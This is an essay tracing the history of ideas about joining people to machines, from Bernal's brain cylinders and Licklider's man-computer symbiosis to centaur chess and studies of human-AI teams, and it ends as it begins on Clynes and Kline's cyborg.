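# Human-machine symbiosis, the cyborg and merging with AI: a history of the ideas

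## What coupling a person to a machine meant before 1960

Human-machine symbiosis, the cyborg and merging with artificial intelligence (AI) all describe proposals to join people to machines more closely than ordinary tool use does. The first two terms date from 1960, when the psychologist J. C. R. Licklider proposed a "man-computer symbiosis", in which a person and a computer would work through a problem together. That same year, Manfred Clynes and Nathan Kline coined "cyborg" for a person with added devices that would let the body live in space. Talk of merging with AI came later, after writers such as the mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge had suggested that people might keep pace with superhuman machines by joining them.

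The shared vocabulary makes these proposals seem more alike than they are. A keyboard, a heart pump and an electrode in the brain connect different parts of a person to different machines, and the people who proposed them wanted different things: quicker thinking, survival in a vacuum, a working arm for an amputee, escape from death. We therefore need to ask what each proposal connects to what, and for what purpose. Otherwise it is easy to mistake success with one kind of connection for evidence that another would work, though we learn very little from a working pacemaker about whether a mind could run on a computer.

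### Four kinds of joining

In a *partnership across a screen or keyboard*, everything that passes between brain and machine goes through the senses and the muscles. To move a pointer across a screen, for example, the person pushes a mouse, the computer moves the pointer, and the person checks the result by eye. Licklider's symbiosis is of this kind, and so is the "augmentation" of human intellect that the engineer Douglas Engelbart proposed soon afterwards.

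A *device that regulates the body* keeps its wearer fit to do the work but does not act on the pointer. An insulin pump, for example, keeps its wearer's blood sugar steady. The cyborg, in its original sense, belongs in this category.

With a *direct link to the brain*, electrodes record brain activity while the person intends the movement, and a computer turns the recording into pointer motion. The hand can lie still or be paralysed. Such equipment is usually called a brain-computer interface (BCI), a device that turns measured brain activity into commands or data for a machine and, in some designs, sends signals back.

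*Transfer of the mind* removes both the hand and the living brain. A program that carries on the person's memories and intentions would issue the command itself. Whether the person has then moved the pointer depends on whether the program is that person, a disputed question that the other kinds of joining do not raise.

The kinds of coupling also differ in how a person would recall a fact. A person working at a keyboard looks the fact up and reads it. A brain link would have to put the fact into the brain, which is a different task from reading an intended movement out of it. If a mind were transferred to a machine, the fact and the person's memory would be in the same machine.

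Transhumanism is the view that people should use technology to exceed present human limits of body, mind and lifespan. The Singularity is Vinge's name for the point at which greater-than-human intelligence makes the future impossible to predict with present models.

### Brains wired to apparatus

The more radical ideas for joining people to machines are older than the electronic computer. In 1929 J. D. Bernal, an Irish crystallographer and committed Marxist, described a direct link to the brain and something close to mind transfer in *The World, the Flesh & the Devil*. According to McCray's *Worldly Devils* (2015), Bernal believed that rational thought and radical new technologies could help society confront the "three enemies of the rational soul" named in his subtitle. The "flesh" was the human body, which Bernal objected to partly because it wasted energy. He wrote that a civilised worker's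 limbs are parasites that take nine-tenths of the energy in the food, even though the worker lives more and more by the brain.

Bernal's scheme starts with an eminent physiologist who breaks his neck or wears out his body, and has to choose between abandoning it and dying. Surgeons could keep his brain alive on fresh blood, as Bernal noted experimenters had already done with a dog. But a brain cut off from the world would be as good as dead, so the surgeons would also connect its nerves to apparatus that sent them messages or received messages from them. If the first patients found this life tolerable, people might routinely have the operation after sixty to a hundred and twenty years in the body, which they could spend on dancing, poetry and love-making.

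The new body would be a short, rigid cylinder. The brain would lie inside in circulating fluid at a uniform temperature, and an artificial heart, lung and digestive system outside the cylinder would supply it with blood. The eyes would look into an optical box that could switch between periscopes, telescopes, microscopes and television. Motor nerves would work appendages like a crustacean's, from fine manipulators to heavy levers. Other organs could be far away, and several people could use them in turn.

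Bernal then reasoned that if a nerve can be connected to an electrical device, the device can connect it to a cell in another person's brain, by wire or by radio. At first people would use such links to pass thoughts more exactly when they worked together. Later the links would become permanent, and several brains would function as one organism with shared memories. A single brain in its cylinder might last three hundred or perhaps a thousand years, but the compound mind, barring cataclysmic accidents, would not die, because new members would replace old ones whose memories were already shared. Later still, synthetic apparatus would replace brain cells, and Bernal held that this would not break the continuity of consciousness. He offered no argument for this claim, although some later schemes for moving minds into machines depend on it.

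Bernal answered one objection, that the surgery is unnecessary because responsive machines outside an unaltered body could give people the control they need. He granted that the first transformed people might perform worse than healthy ones. He replied that they would still be better off than dead, and that sooner or later the human body and mind would limit further development. The first point applies only to the dying and the second is a forecast, so the objection still stands for healthy people who can control machines by external means such as a keyboard.

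Bernal called his account of the surgery a fable, but he gave the whole scheme, or something like it, "about an even chance of occurring". The scheme included the settlement of space, where he thought conditions would suit mechanised people better than organic ones. A newspaper notice, *The Man of the Future*, ran under the heading "Brain in Machinery Network" and called the book briskly dogmatic. Science-fiction writers drew on the book for decades, according to SF Encyclopedia's *Bernal, J D*, and Olaf Stapledon acknowledged his debt to it in the preface to *Star Maker* (1937). The machines in Bernal's chapter on the body are organs and instruments, not rivals to the people who use them.

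The American engineer Vannevar Bush also came to the subject of nerves, through office work. Bush (1945), in *As We May Think*, was mainly concerned with the scientific record, which had grown too large for anyone to consult. He proposed the memex, an imaginary desk with a keyboard, translucent screens and a store of microfilm, where one person would keep all their books, notes and letters. The owner could also link any two items, so that with one on screen, the other could be called up with a button. A reader who wanted to know why the short Turkish bow had beaten the English longbow could build a "trail" from an encyclopedia to a history to a textbook on elasticity, and give a friend a copy years later. Bush described the desk as an intimate supplement to memory. The desk and its owner form a partnership in the sense defined above, with film in place of a computer.

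In the closing pages Bush asked whether the desk, or at least the keyboard, was needed. Every step in making or absorbing a record involves one of the senses, as when we touch keys, speak and listen, or read. What the eye sees travels to the brain as electrical vibrations in the optic nerve. Bush called this an exact analogy to the cable of a television set, which an eavesdropper can tap by induction without touching it. The nerves of a typist's arm also carry the information that tells her fingers which keys to strike. He asked whether a machine might intercept those currents, and whether sound could reach the nerves of deaf people without first becoming mechanical vibration. He added that electrodes on the skull already produced pen traces bearing some relation to events in the brain, though the traces were unintelligible except where they revealed certain gross disorders.

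Bush offered this as a suggestion and said that it hardly warranted prediction. His caution was justified, because the analogy with a television cable passes over the problem of interpreting the nerve's signals, which is harder than detecting them. The optic nerve has about a million fibres, and engineers did not design their code as they did the television cable's.

### Feedback, homeostasis and the closed loop

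Neither Bernal nor Bush had a general account of how nerves and machines would work together once connected. The mathematician Norbert Wiener and his colleagues supplied one in the 1940s, and its central idea was feedback.

A thermostat is the usual example of feedback. It measures the temperature of a room, turns the heating on if the room is colder than the setting, and turns it off once the room is warm enough. This is feedback because the effect of each action provides information for the next one. Engineers call a system that measures its own effect and uses the measurement to correct itself a closed loop. A heater on a timer is an open loop. It doesn't measure the temperature, so it will keep heating a room that the sun has already warmed.

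The human body controls its own temperature in much the same way. It sweats and widens the blood vessels in the skin when the blood is too warm, and shivers when the blood is too cold. Physiologists use the term homeostasis for the way the body automatically keeps quantities such as temperature and blood pressure within limits.

Wiener came to the subject through work on anti-aircraft guns. In *Cybernetics*, Wiener (1948) recounts that he and the engineer Julian Bigelow were trying to predict where an aeroplane would be by the time a shell arrived. The aiming system usually included a human gunner, and the target always had a pilot, so Wiener and Bigelow had to describe both people mathematically, as parts of the machinery they controlled. They concluded that feedback is extremely important in voluntary action. When someone picks up a pencil, the nervous system receives continuous information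 about how far the hand still is from the pencil and guides the movement to reduce that distance, without the person deciding which muscles to contract.

Wiener and Bigelow could check one consequence of the idea. In a steering engine, a correction that is too strong and too late overshoots, the next correction overshoots further the other way, and the rudder swings wildly. They asked the physiologist Arturo Rosenblueth whether any patients behaved like this when they reached for something. He replied at once that some did, in a condition called purpose tremor, which doctors often found with injury to the cerebellum, a part of the brain at the back of the skull. The match was only qualitative at that stage, but Wiener and Bigelow had predicted the pattern from steering gear without knowing the medicine.

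In 1947 the group named its field cybernetics, from the Greek for steersman. Wiener meant the name to cover the theory of control and communication in both animals and machines. According to *The Birth of Cybernetics*, the founding move was to generalise feedback as far as possible, so that one analysis of purposeful behaviour covered automatic machinery, organisms and intentional human action. This analysis concerns how things behave and leaves open what they are made of. For Wiener, a message could travel by electrical, mechanical or nervous means. A single feedback loop can therefore run partly through a body and partly through a machine, provided that each part receives the signals it needs.

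That condition applies to artificial limbs. In the early 1950s Wiener observed that the signals that once controlled a lost limb are still present in the amputee's body. A machine might pick them up, and the wearer could then move an artificial arm by trying to move the missing one. But Dudley Childress, writing on the control of artificial limbs, reports Wiener's conviction that adequate control also required receptors, that is, some substitute for the sense of touch and position. Patients who have lost the feeling of where their limbs are cannot pick up a pencil unless sight or some other sense makes up for the loss. Similarly, the wearer of an artificial hand without feeling has to watch it constantly, which Childress notes can impose a mental load.

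Wiener was also interested in replacing lost senses. The proceedings of the Macy conferences, ten meetings on feedback between 1946 and 1953, include his short contribution *Sensory Prosthesises*. Mills (2011), in *On Disability and Cybernetics*, writes about his "hearing glove", a device for conveying sound to deaf people through touch. The limb work led to a device after Wiener had another accident, breaking a hip in the early 1960s. His conversations with the surgeon Melvin Glimcher turned to joining people and machines and, according to Harvard Medicine (2018), led to the Boston Arm of 1968. Electrodes taped to the skin picked up faint signals from the remaining biceps or triceps, and a battery-powered motor bent the elbow. The engineer Robert Mann (2002), who worked on the arm, also traces his research on limbs to Wiener's accident. The arm used signals from muscle, with no direct connection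 to the brain, and was meant to restore a lost function.

### Amplifying intelligence

The British psychiatrist W. Ross Ashby wanted to amplify intelligence beyond what any person had ever had. In *Design for an Intelligence Amplifier*, Ashby (1956) began by comparing this with physical power. He wrote that the real advance in power for heavy work came when Watt tapped the power in nature, whereas the Romans, short of strength, might have thought of breeding stronger slaves. A modern workman has a thousand horsepower at his disposal, while his own muscles supply about a tenth of one. An intelligence amplifier with the same ratio, ten thousand to one, would give a person of average intelligence an I.Q. of a million.

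Ashby argued that such a device would amplify selection, because solving a problem means selecting the right answer from the possible ones. Producing possible answers is easy. The equation cos²*x* + sin²*x* = 1 has thirteen symbols, and if each could be any of fifty signs, there are 50¹³, or about 2⁷³, strings of that length. By his calculation, the random collisions of molecules in one cubic centimetre of air produce the right string, in a suitable code, more than a hundred thousand times a second, but the air has no means of rejecting the wrong ones.

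Selection, unlike the production of possibilities, seems to have a limit, since a machine can select only what its designer built it to select. Ashby answered with the example of a stoker who keeps a factory running by shovelling coal. The stoker uses his muscles only to bring into action the thing that turns the wheels. Similarly, a gardener who chooses a sieve is choosing what will separate the stones from the soil. In a third example, which Ashby quantified, a man chooses between the only two plumbers he knows, a selection of one bit. His secretary then finds the chosen plumber's number among 50,000 in the directory, so his one-bit choice has determined a selection of log₂ 50,000, or about 15.6 bits.

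The amplifier would work by feedback. Two systems that act on each other can settle only when both are at rest. The designer therefore builds a machine that rests only when a chosen condition holds, and couples it to the system that has the problem. Until the condition holds, the machine keeps sending random changes into that system. Ashby had already built a small example, the homeostat, which kept switching at random among some 300,000 combinations of settings until its four needles were stable at the centre. His larger example was an economy, where the chosen condition was fewer than 100,000 unemployed and a minimum family income above £500 a year. He regarded this as the same kind of problem as staying alive, which also requires keeping certain variables within limits.

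The obvious difficulty is time. With a thousand unknowns and a hundred possible values for each, a machine would face 100¹⁰⁰⁰ combinations, too many to search at any speed. If it could settle each unknown separately, it would need only 100,000 trials, which would take a little over a day at one a second. Whether such a search is practical therefore depends on how far real problems can be divided into parts that can be solved separately. Ashby thought that social and economic problems often could be, but he admitted that nobody had explored the question adequately. His arithmetic also omits the work of the people who compiled the telephone directory, which supplied the secretary's extra 14.6 bits.

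TIME's *Science* section compared Ashby's invention to a bulldozer, whose engine amplifies the muscles of the man who controls it. But Ashby's machine has no equivalent of a driver. A person states the condition and builds the machine, which then searches without further human involvement. "Intelligence amplification" (IA) later came to mean raising human intelligence with machines, as opposed to building intelligence in a machine alone. By that definition, Ashby's amplifier is an example of artificial intelligence rather than IA.

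## Man-computer symbiosis and the augmentation of intellect

Ashby's amplifier would have searched for answers without a human operator. In *Man-Computer Symbiosis*, Licklider (1960) proposed a computer that would work continuously with a person, each doing what the other did badly. He took the word symbiosis from biology, using the example of the fig tree, which is pollinated only by the insect *Blastophaga*. The insect's larvae live and feed in the tree's ovary, so each species depends on the other. Licklider hoped for an equally tight coupling between human brains and computers, in a partnership that would "think as no human brain has ever thought". They would be connected through screens, keys, pens and speech rather than a physical link to the brain.

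### Licklider's partner

Licklider distinguished symbiosis from two kinds of system that already existed. In the first, which J. D. North had called "mechanically extended man", the person supplied the initiative, the direction and the standard of success, and the machine only extended an arm or an eye. In the second, people helped the machine. The operators who remained in some large automated control systems mainly did the jobs that had proved infeasible to automate. Licklider called these systems semi-automatic because their builders had aimed at full automation and fallen short.

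In 1960, computers could only solve problems that someone had already formulated in full. Licklider wanted a machine that could take part while a person was still working out the question, and answer at the speed of conversation. To show why, he asked readers to imagine directing a battle with the computers of the time. The commander formulates the problem today and spends tomorrow with a programmer. Next week the computer takes 5 minutes to assemble the program and 47 seconds to run it. The battle is over by the time it delivers a twenty-foot sheet of numbers, which only suggest a tactic that needs further simulation.

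Licklider's evidence that this would help came from his own work. In the spring and summer of 1957, he tried to record what he did during the hours he regarded as work, but keeping records soon became his main activity, so he settled for less detail than he had planned. Even from this rough record, he found that about 85 per cent of his "thinking" time went into getting into a position to think, to decide or to learn something he needed. He spent hours plotting graphs, or teaching an assistant to plot them, and saw the answer as soon as a graph was finished. Once he had to compare six sets of results on how well listeners understand speech against noise. No two experimenters had defined the ratio of speech to noise in the same way, so he spent several hours calculating comparable figures, then a few seconds comparing them. He was also embarrassed to notice that he had often chosen problems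 by whether he could manage the clerical work.

If a machine did that 85 per cent, the preparation, instantly, the same work would go nearly seven times as fast (1/0.15). If the machine only halved the preparation time, the work would go about 1.7 times as fast (1/(0.15 + 0.425)).

Licklider studied only his own work, so his result does not show how common the pattern was. He wrote that he hoped it was untypical but feared it was not. He also decided for himself what counted as preparation. Some of that preparation, such as learning, has to be done by the person, so even a perfect machine could not have taken over the whole 85 per cent.

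Licklider divided the work between people and computers according to their strengths. People are "noisy, narrow-band devices", he wrote, but their nervous systems have many channels active at once, and they can change their plans when they learn something new. Computers are fast and accurate, but they do only one or a few elementary operations at a time and follow their programs. People would therefore set the goals, form hypotheses, choose the criteria and judge the results. They would also handle very improbable events, which together are often too likely to ignore. The computer would turn a hypothesis into a model, test it against data, run simulations and plot the results however the person asked. It would also do some diagnosis and pattern-matching, but in a clearly secondary role.

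Licklider did not expect this division to last. People would supply the goals "of course, at least in the early years", but he thought it entirely possible that machines would eventually outdo the brain in most of the functions then considered uniquely human. A program by Herbert Gelernter already proved theorems in plane geometry at about the pace of Brooklyn high-school students, and made similar mistakes. Licklider preferred not to argue with enthusiasts for artificial intelligence, and conceded "dominance in the distant future of cerebration to machines alone".

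Licklider predicted an interim in which people and computers working together would make the main intellectual advances. A study group on Air Force research had estimated that machines alone would not do much thinking of military significance before 1980. Licklider reckoned that this left five years to develop symbiosis and fifteen to use it. He added that the fifteen "may be 10 or 500", and that those years should be the most creative and exciting in intellectual history.

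If use began in 1965, the interim would end somewhere between 1975 and 2465, a range so wide that almost no outcome could contradict it. But part of the idea can be tested. As long as the interim lasts in a field, a person with a computer should do better than either alone. It ends in that field when the computer does better without the person.

### What the partnership needed

Most of the equipment Licklider's symbiosis required did not exist. A large computer was too fast and too expensive to sit idle while one person thought. The remedy was time-sharing, in which a computer switches so quickly among many users that each seems to have it to themselves. He imagined "thinking centers" ten or fifteen years ahead that would combine a library with a computer, connected to each other by wide-band lines and to their users by leased lines. Storing any appreciable part of the technical literature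 in computer memory would take billions of bits and cost billions of dollars, so he expected people to go on using books.

Licklider thought language might be the most serious obstacle to symbiosis. When we instruct a person, we state a goal and say how to recognise success, but a programmer had to give a computer every step. He observed that nobody leaves Boston for Los Angeles with a detailed specification of the route. Paraphrasing Wiener's account of feedback, he wrote that travellers instead keep reducing the amount by which they are not yet in the smog. Programs that found their own way to a stated goal had so far only shown that this was possible in principle.

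Displays and controls were the least advanced part. Most computers offered nothing quicker than an electric typewriter, and Licklider wanted a desk surface on which the person and the computer could both draw and write. He was too hopeful about speech recognition. He reported that several organisations would gladly commit to building a recogniser for about 2,000 clearly spoken words in five years. Harpy, a program completed at Carnegie Mellon University in 1976, could recognise only about a thousand.

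In October 1962 Licklider became the first head of the Information Processing Techniques Office at the Advanced Research Projects Agency (ARPA), the US Defense Department's agency for long-range research, where he could fund some of what was missing. Until he left in 1964, he spent much of the office's budget on time-sharing, most prominently on Project MAC at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. In 1963 he wrote to the groups he funded about how their separate machines and programs might work together, addressing them as members of an "Intergalactic Computer Network". His successors at the office built the ARPANET, which first connected computers at different sites in 1969. He also gave early support to the small California project of Douglas Engelbart, who had a different idea of what the computer was for.

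### Engelbart's trained human being

Engelbart (1962), in *Augmenting Human Intellect*, a report for the Air Force Office of Scientific Research, started from the premise that the complexity of the world's problems was growing faster than population or output, and that the problems were becoming more urgent. He defined augmenting the intellect as increasing a person's capability to approach a complex problem, understand it as far as necessary and derive solutions. The person might be a diplomat, a designer or a physicist, and the problem might last twenty minutes or twenty years.

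Nobody meets such problems with native ability alone, Engelbart argued. He described four kinds of help that a culture provides:

- artifacts, the physical objects that people use to handle things or symbols;
- language, by which he meant both the concepts into which a person divides the world and the symbols for them;
- methodology, the procedures and strategies with which a person organises the work;
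- training, which brings skill with the other three to the point where they are useful.

Engelbart wanted to improve, as a whole, what he called the H-LAM/T system, a human using the language, artifacts and methodology in which he is trained. A new computer would change only the artifacts, and Engelbart expected the largest gains from changing all the elements together.

He explained why with the example of writing a memo. This involves planning, developing the subject, composing text, producing copies and distributing them, as well as an executive process that decides what to do next. Each consists of smaller processes, down to individual pencil strokes. The person carries out some of them alone, the artifact carries out others alone, and many need both.

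Engelbart then gave an example of how a small improvement near the bottom of this hierarchy could reorganise everything above it. He imagined a typewriter that would copy any typed passage as the writer ran a stylus over it. This would make redrafting easier, so a writer could put down thoughts in any order and sort them afterwards. It would then be practical to keep larger files and follow more complicated lines of thought.

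Engelbart at first rejected Ashby's term "intelligence amplification" for his work, because he wanted to match people's existing intelligence better to problems, not to make them cleverer. He later accepted the term on the understanding that the amplified intelligence would belong to the whole H-LAM/T system, while the person's native intelligence would stay the same.

In the report's only experiment, Engelbart and his colleagues fastened a pencil to a brick and wrote with it. He suspected that the tools people use to handle symbols outside their heads affect both their language and their thinking, and it was simpler to make those tools worse than to improve them. The group wrote more slowly and less precisely. When they hurried, they had to write larger, and writing a passage twice tired the hand and arm. Engelbart reasoned that a civilisation with no better pencil would have kept its records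 differently, discouraged long calculations and arguments, and ended up with different concepts.

The trial supports only the first step of that reasoning, which few people would have doubted. Testing whether clumsy writing changes thought would require studying people who had written that way for years. Engelbart (1963) illustrated the same hypothesis in *A Conceptual Framework for the Augmentation of Man's Intellect* by imagining a cheap portable device that could find any dictionary definition in under three seconds, and asking how vocabulary and schooling would change if everyone carried one.

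Engelbart described an architect working at a screen three feet on a side to show what a better artifact might do. The computer, which Engelbart called the "clerk", shows a steep hillside in perspective. When the architect points to two places, the distance and the difference in height appear beside the view. He enters a six-inch floor slab and concrete walls eight feet high, and a structure appears in the excavation. He wants to know whether glare from the windows could blind a driver on the road above, and the computer calculates that one window will reflect strongly onto the road between 6 and 6:30 on midsummer mornings. It can also trace the future occupants' daily routines and show where they will get in each other's way. The architect makes every design decision, and the finished plan goes onto a tape that a builder or client can explore and annotate.

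On 9 December 1968, Engelbart demonstrated the oN-Line System (NLS), which his group at the Stanford Research Institute had built, to a computer conference in San Francisco. For about ninety minutes he sat at a console, moving a pointer with a mouse, which the group had invented, rearranging a shopping list, and following links from one document to another. He also worked on a shared text with a colleague about thirty miles away, whose face appeared on the same screen. The audience could see that the system worked, but not whether it helped people solve harder problems, because its inventor was the user and there was no comparison with other methods.

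The mouse, links and shared text of Engelbart's NLS eventually reached ordinary office computers, but without much of the methodology and training that he considered equally necessary. Computer makers also left out the five-key pad that NLS users learned to operate with the left hand, entering letters by pressing combinations of keys.

Licklider and Engelbart both wanted to put one person in front of a responsive computer, but they saw the computer differently. Licklider treated it as a partner with its own improving abilities. Such a partner can be compared with the person, and may some day prove more capable. Engelbart treated the computer as an artifact like the pencil, so any gain went to the person using it. He expected gains to continue as long as any discipline that could contribute was still advancing, and compared them to the progress in personal travel since the horse and the sailing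 boat.

Engelbart's scheme is more encouraging, but it is less useful for judging what happens if the artifact can do the whole job. He treated motivation, purpose and will as human, but his classification allows processes to move from the person to the artifact, and these might include the executive process that decides what to do next. We would then have to return to Licklider's question of whether the person still adds anything.

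### Human-computer chess teams

Chess provides a fuller answer to that question than most fields do. In 1997 IBM's Deep Blue computer beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in a match. The next year Kasparov played Veselin Topalov in León, Spain, in a format he called Advanced Chess, in which each player could consult a computer. They drew 3–3, although Kasparov had beaten Topalov 4–0 at rapid chess a month earlier without computers. Kasparov later explained that the machines had cancelled his advantage in calculating tactics.

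"Freestyle" tournaments then let players use any computer help they liked. *Freestyle Chess Versus Computers Alone* counts eight large ones between 2005 and 2008, all online. People called the human-computer teams centaurs. According to Shoresh (2024), in *Modeling the Centaur*, they did better than the best humans and the best machines alone, even though the programs they used were already stronger than any human player.

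Two American amateurs who ran three computers at once won the first event in the series. *What Counts as Strategic Reasoning?* (2026), a review of chess research, describes Kasparov's conclusion that skill in managing several chess programs could make up for weaker play. According to Marginal Revolution's *“Centaur chess” is now run by computers* (2024), the human decided which program to follow when the programs gave conflicting advice. The people in these teams mostly did not add moves of their own.

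No single match marks the end of the centaurs' lead. Marginal Revolution's *What are humans still good for?* (2013), a post on an economics blog that drew on a discussion among computer-chess enthusiasts, reported that the best human-computer teams were ahead of the programs in about 2008, at ninety minutes a game. By 2013 some commentators thought that humans no longer added value at this speed. At faster speeds, human interference might add only noise or even do harm. People still seemed to help in correspondence chess, which allows about a day for each move, and Tim, a contributor to an academic mailing list, made the same point in 2016. By 2024 the blog's view was that engines had for years been too strong for the human's role to make sense. Strong engines now worked on quite different principles, so choosing between them had become worthwhile again, but a program made that choice.

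Shoresh has since studied that choice directly, using simulated teams that paired Maia, a network trained to imitate human players, with Leela, an engine that had learned by playing against itself. A third component chose whose move to play. The pair had high potential to outperform either member alone, so a much weaker player can still find moves that a stronger one misses. But a network with no chess expertise, which learned to choose between the moves by trial and error, chose better than an expert. A weaker partner's moves may therefore remain useful even when a human is no longer needed to choose between them.

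At tournament speed, the interim in chess lasted roughly ten to fifteen years from 1998, which is near the bottom of Licklider's range. The dates are approximate because they rest largely on the opinions of players and bloggers. Chess is also an unusually hard case for human partners. Licklider expected people to contribute mainly by setting goals and deciding what counts as success, and the rules of chess already fix both.

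### Experiments on people working with AI

For other kinds of work, *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) provides the broadest evidence. They looked for experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023 that reported how well people alone, AI alone, and the two together performed the same task. Of the 5,126 papers they found, 74 qualified. These contained 106 experiments and 370 comparisons, on tasks such as classifying images and detecting fake reviews.

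To combine them, they expressed each result as Hedges' *g*. This is the difference between two average scores divided by their pooled standard deviation, with a small correction for small samples:

*g* ≈ (team average − baseline average) / standard deviation

A *g* of +0.5 means the average team scored half a standard deviation above the baseline. The choice of baseline matters because a team can beat the person but lose to the AI. Vaccaro and colleagues therefore speak of "synergy" only where the team beats both.

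| Comparison | *g* | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Team against the person alone | +0.64 | 0.53 to 0.74 |
| Team against the better of the two alone | −0.23 | −0.39 to −0.07 |
| The same, in tasks of deciding between options | −0.27 | −0.44 to −0.10 |
| The same, in tasks of creating content | +0.19 | −0.09 to 0.48 |
| The same, where the person was stronger than the AI | +0.46 | 0.28 to 0.66 |
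| The same, where the AI was stronger than the person | −0.54 | −0.71 to −0.37 |

On average, people working with AI did better than people alone, but worse than whichever was better alone, the person or the AI. One of the researchers told MIT Sloan that many people would have assumed the opposite.

One set of experiments in the sample shows how the results in the last two rows come about. The researchers used the same interface, the same pool of participants and an AI that was right 73 per cent of the time, and changed only the task. When the task was spotting fake hotel reviews, people alone were right 55 per cent of the time and the team 69 per cent, four points below the AI alone. When it was classifying birds, people alone were right 81 per cent of the time and the team 90 per cent, better than either people or the AI alone. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at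 a task also know when to overrule the machine, though they did not test this explanation.

Licklider's more modest prediction, that the partnership would do much better than a person alone, fits these results well. So does his concession, since a person with the last word tends to make the result worse once the AI is stronger. But most of the experiments tested a different arrangement from his. In more than 95 per cent of the systems, the AI gave advice on a case and the person then made the final decision on that same case. Only three experiments gave the person and the AI separate parts of the task in advance, as Licklider had proposed. Their average effect was +0.22, based on four comparisons, which are too few to distinguish it from zero. The selection rule also excluded tasks that neither party could do alone, where a real symbiosis would have the most to offer.

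The results behind the average vary widely between experiments, and the better-of-two baseline is slightly harsh because the higher of two imprecise scores tends to be one that luck has raised. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) also points out that the experiments predate the leading language models and mostly involve systems that sort things into categories. Later trials with generative AI, which produces text and other content, have often found large gains for less experienced workers, but also some losses. In a trial with consultants that the paper cites, AI users completed 12.2 per cent more tasks and worked 25.1 per cent faster on work within the AI's abilities. On a task just outside those abilities, they were 19 percentage points less likely to answer correctly.

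In *AutoAnalysis*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) repeated the exercise for generative AI alone, with almost entirely different studies. AI agents, programs that carry out many steps of a task on their own, searched for the studies, read them and extracted 1,955 comparisons from 420 papers. Teams again beat people alone, by 0.53, and again fell short of the better partner working alone, by 0.35 (interval 0.18 to 0.52). The second figure rests on only 171 comparisons because most experimenters never measured the AI by itself. Without that measurement, a study can show that AI helps people but not that the people are needed. Teams did better where the person and the AI handled different parts of the work, as Licklider would have predicted, though the analysis cannot establish that dividing the work caused the improvement. The authors checked the agents' work themselves, using only 30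 papers at each stage.

Engelbart's framework suggests another weakness in this literature, the participants' lack of training. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human-AI synergy*, re-examined the 74 papers of the 2024 analysis and found that a typical participant came for one session, judged about 30 cases without any practice, and never learned whether an answer had been right. Only 10 of the 74 studies told participants the correct outcome. The effect of teaming, relative to the better partner, was +0.12 in those studies and −0.17 in the rest. Neither figure is clearly different from zero, and the evidence for a gap between them is tentative.

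The contrast was sharper when the AI also explained its answers, at +0.30 with outcome feedback and −0.31 without it. Berger and colleagues conclude that explanations help only people who can learn from results when to believe them. No study had varied the feedback within one experiment, so other differences between the studies might explain the pattern. Still, people probably can't judge a partner's reliability without ever seeing its mistakes. The average may be poor partly because experiments supplied an artifact but left out most of the training.

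### Who sets the priorities in AI research

Experiments with set tasks leave out the choice of what to work on. In *Research acceleration* (September 2026), the AI company OpenAI reported that people still set its research priorities, judged which ideas and results to pursue, and decided whether to scale, pause or deploy systems. The company also announced that it now had an "automated research intern", a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. By mid-August, OpenAI's research staff were using 3.1 working days of agent effort for every working day of human labour.

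This is close to the division of labour that Licklider proposed in 1960, in which humans set the goals and evaluate the results. OpenAI sorted the agents' output by type of work and found that every category had grown since January, but high-level planning was still a minimal fraction of the output. Even so, machines now do much more than the clerical work Licklider had in mind. Agents write the code, monitor the experiments and troubleshoot failures, and researchers can give them a goal without specifying every step.

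OpenAI also expects that as automation proceeds, the tasks that are hardest to automate will take up more of the researchers' effort and hold back the rest of the work. This problem follows from Licklider's 85 per cent. A company whose agents did all the preparation would still move only as fast as its people could choose and judge, unless it automated choosing and judging too.

It is harder to tell how much the people contribute. Over half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks involved at least one human intervention, which OpenAI takes to mean that agents still need considerable steering. But the company did not report how often the agents would have succeeded without intervention, so its figures cannot be used to test for synergy, which requires a comparison with the machine alone. An AI classifier judged which tasks had succeeded, and OpenAI calls its measurements preliminary. Skill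 in using the agents also seems to vary widely among the staff. The median researcher used more than $600 of computing a day and the top tenth more than $7,000. Fortune (2026) describes a few users who seem comfortable running many agents and a majority who use them more hesitantly. Engelbart attributed this kind of difference to methodology and training.

People set the priorities, but that does not prove that they set them better than a machine would. OpenAI has a separate reason to leave those decisions to people, because it makes further automation conditional on preserving human control. A researcher who decides what is worth studying is a partner in Licklider's sense, but one who steps in whenever an agent gets stuck halfway through a six-hour task is more like the operators of the semi-automatic systems he described, who did what the engineers had not yet been able to automate. OpenAI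 aims to have an automated AI researcher, working under human supervision, by March 2028.

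## The cyborg: adapting the body to space

In 1960, the year Licklider hoped that machines would take over routine thinking, Manfred Clynes and Nathan Kline proposed using machines for the routine work of keeping the body alive. Both worked at Rockland State, a psychiatric hospital in Orangeburg, New York, where Clynes designed instruments for physiology and Kline, a psychiatrist who studied drugs, directed research. They presented their ideas to an Air Force symposium on spaceflight in May. That September, in *Cyborgs and space*, they argued that it would be more logical to alter the body to suit space than to supply it with an earthly environment there.

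Clynes and Kline compared an astronaut in a sealed cabin to a fish that tries to live on land by carrying a little water with it. "The bubble all too easily bursts," they wrote. A fish that had mastered biochemistry and engineering, and had a good laboratory, might build an instrument that let it breathe air.

The fish comparison makes their case look stronger than it is, because the air on land contains the oxygen a fish needs, and space has no such supply. However engineers change an astronaut's body, the oxygen has to come from the spacecraft or from recycling, so astronauts must always bring some of Earth's environment with them. Clynes and Kline allowed for this by proposing a partial adaptation.

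Clynes and Kline coined "cyborg", short for cybernetic organism, for a body with "exogenous components extending the self-regulatory control function of the organism". These components, added from outside, had to adapt the organism to new environments and work without conscious attention, as the glands and the autonomic nervous system do when they maintain homeostasis. An astronaut who had to keep checking and adjusting equipment to stay alive would be a slave to the machine. The cyborg's devices would regulate the body and leave the person "free to explore, to create, to think, and to feel". The proposal offered no increase in intelligence or strength.

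### The pump and the control loop

S. Rose had already developed one component, a capsule that surgeons could bury in the body, where it injected a drug slowly and continuously by osmosis. Inside, a cellophane membrane separated water from a rubber bag of dye solution. Water passed through the membrane into the dye, and the bag swelled and pushed the drug out. The thickness and area of the cellophane set the injection rate.

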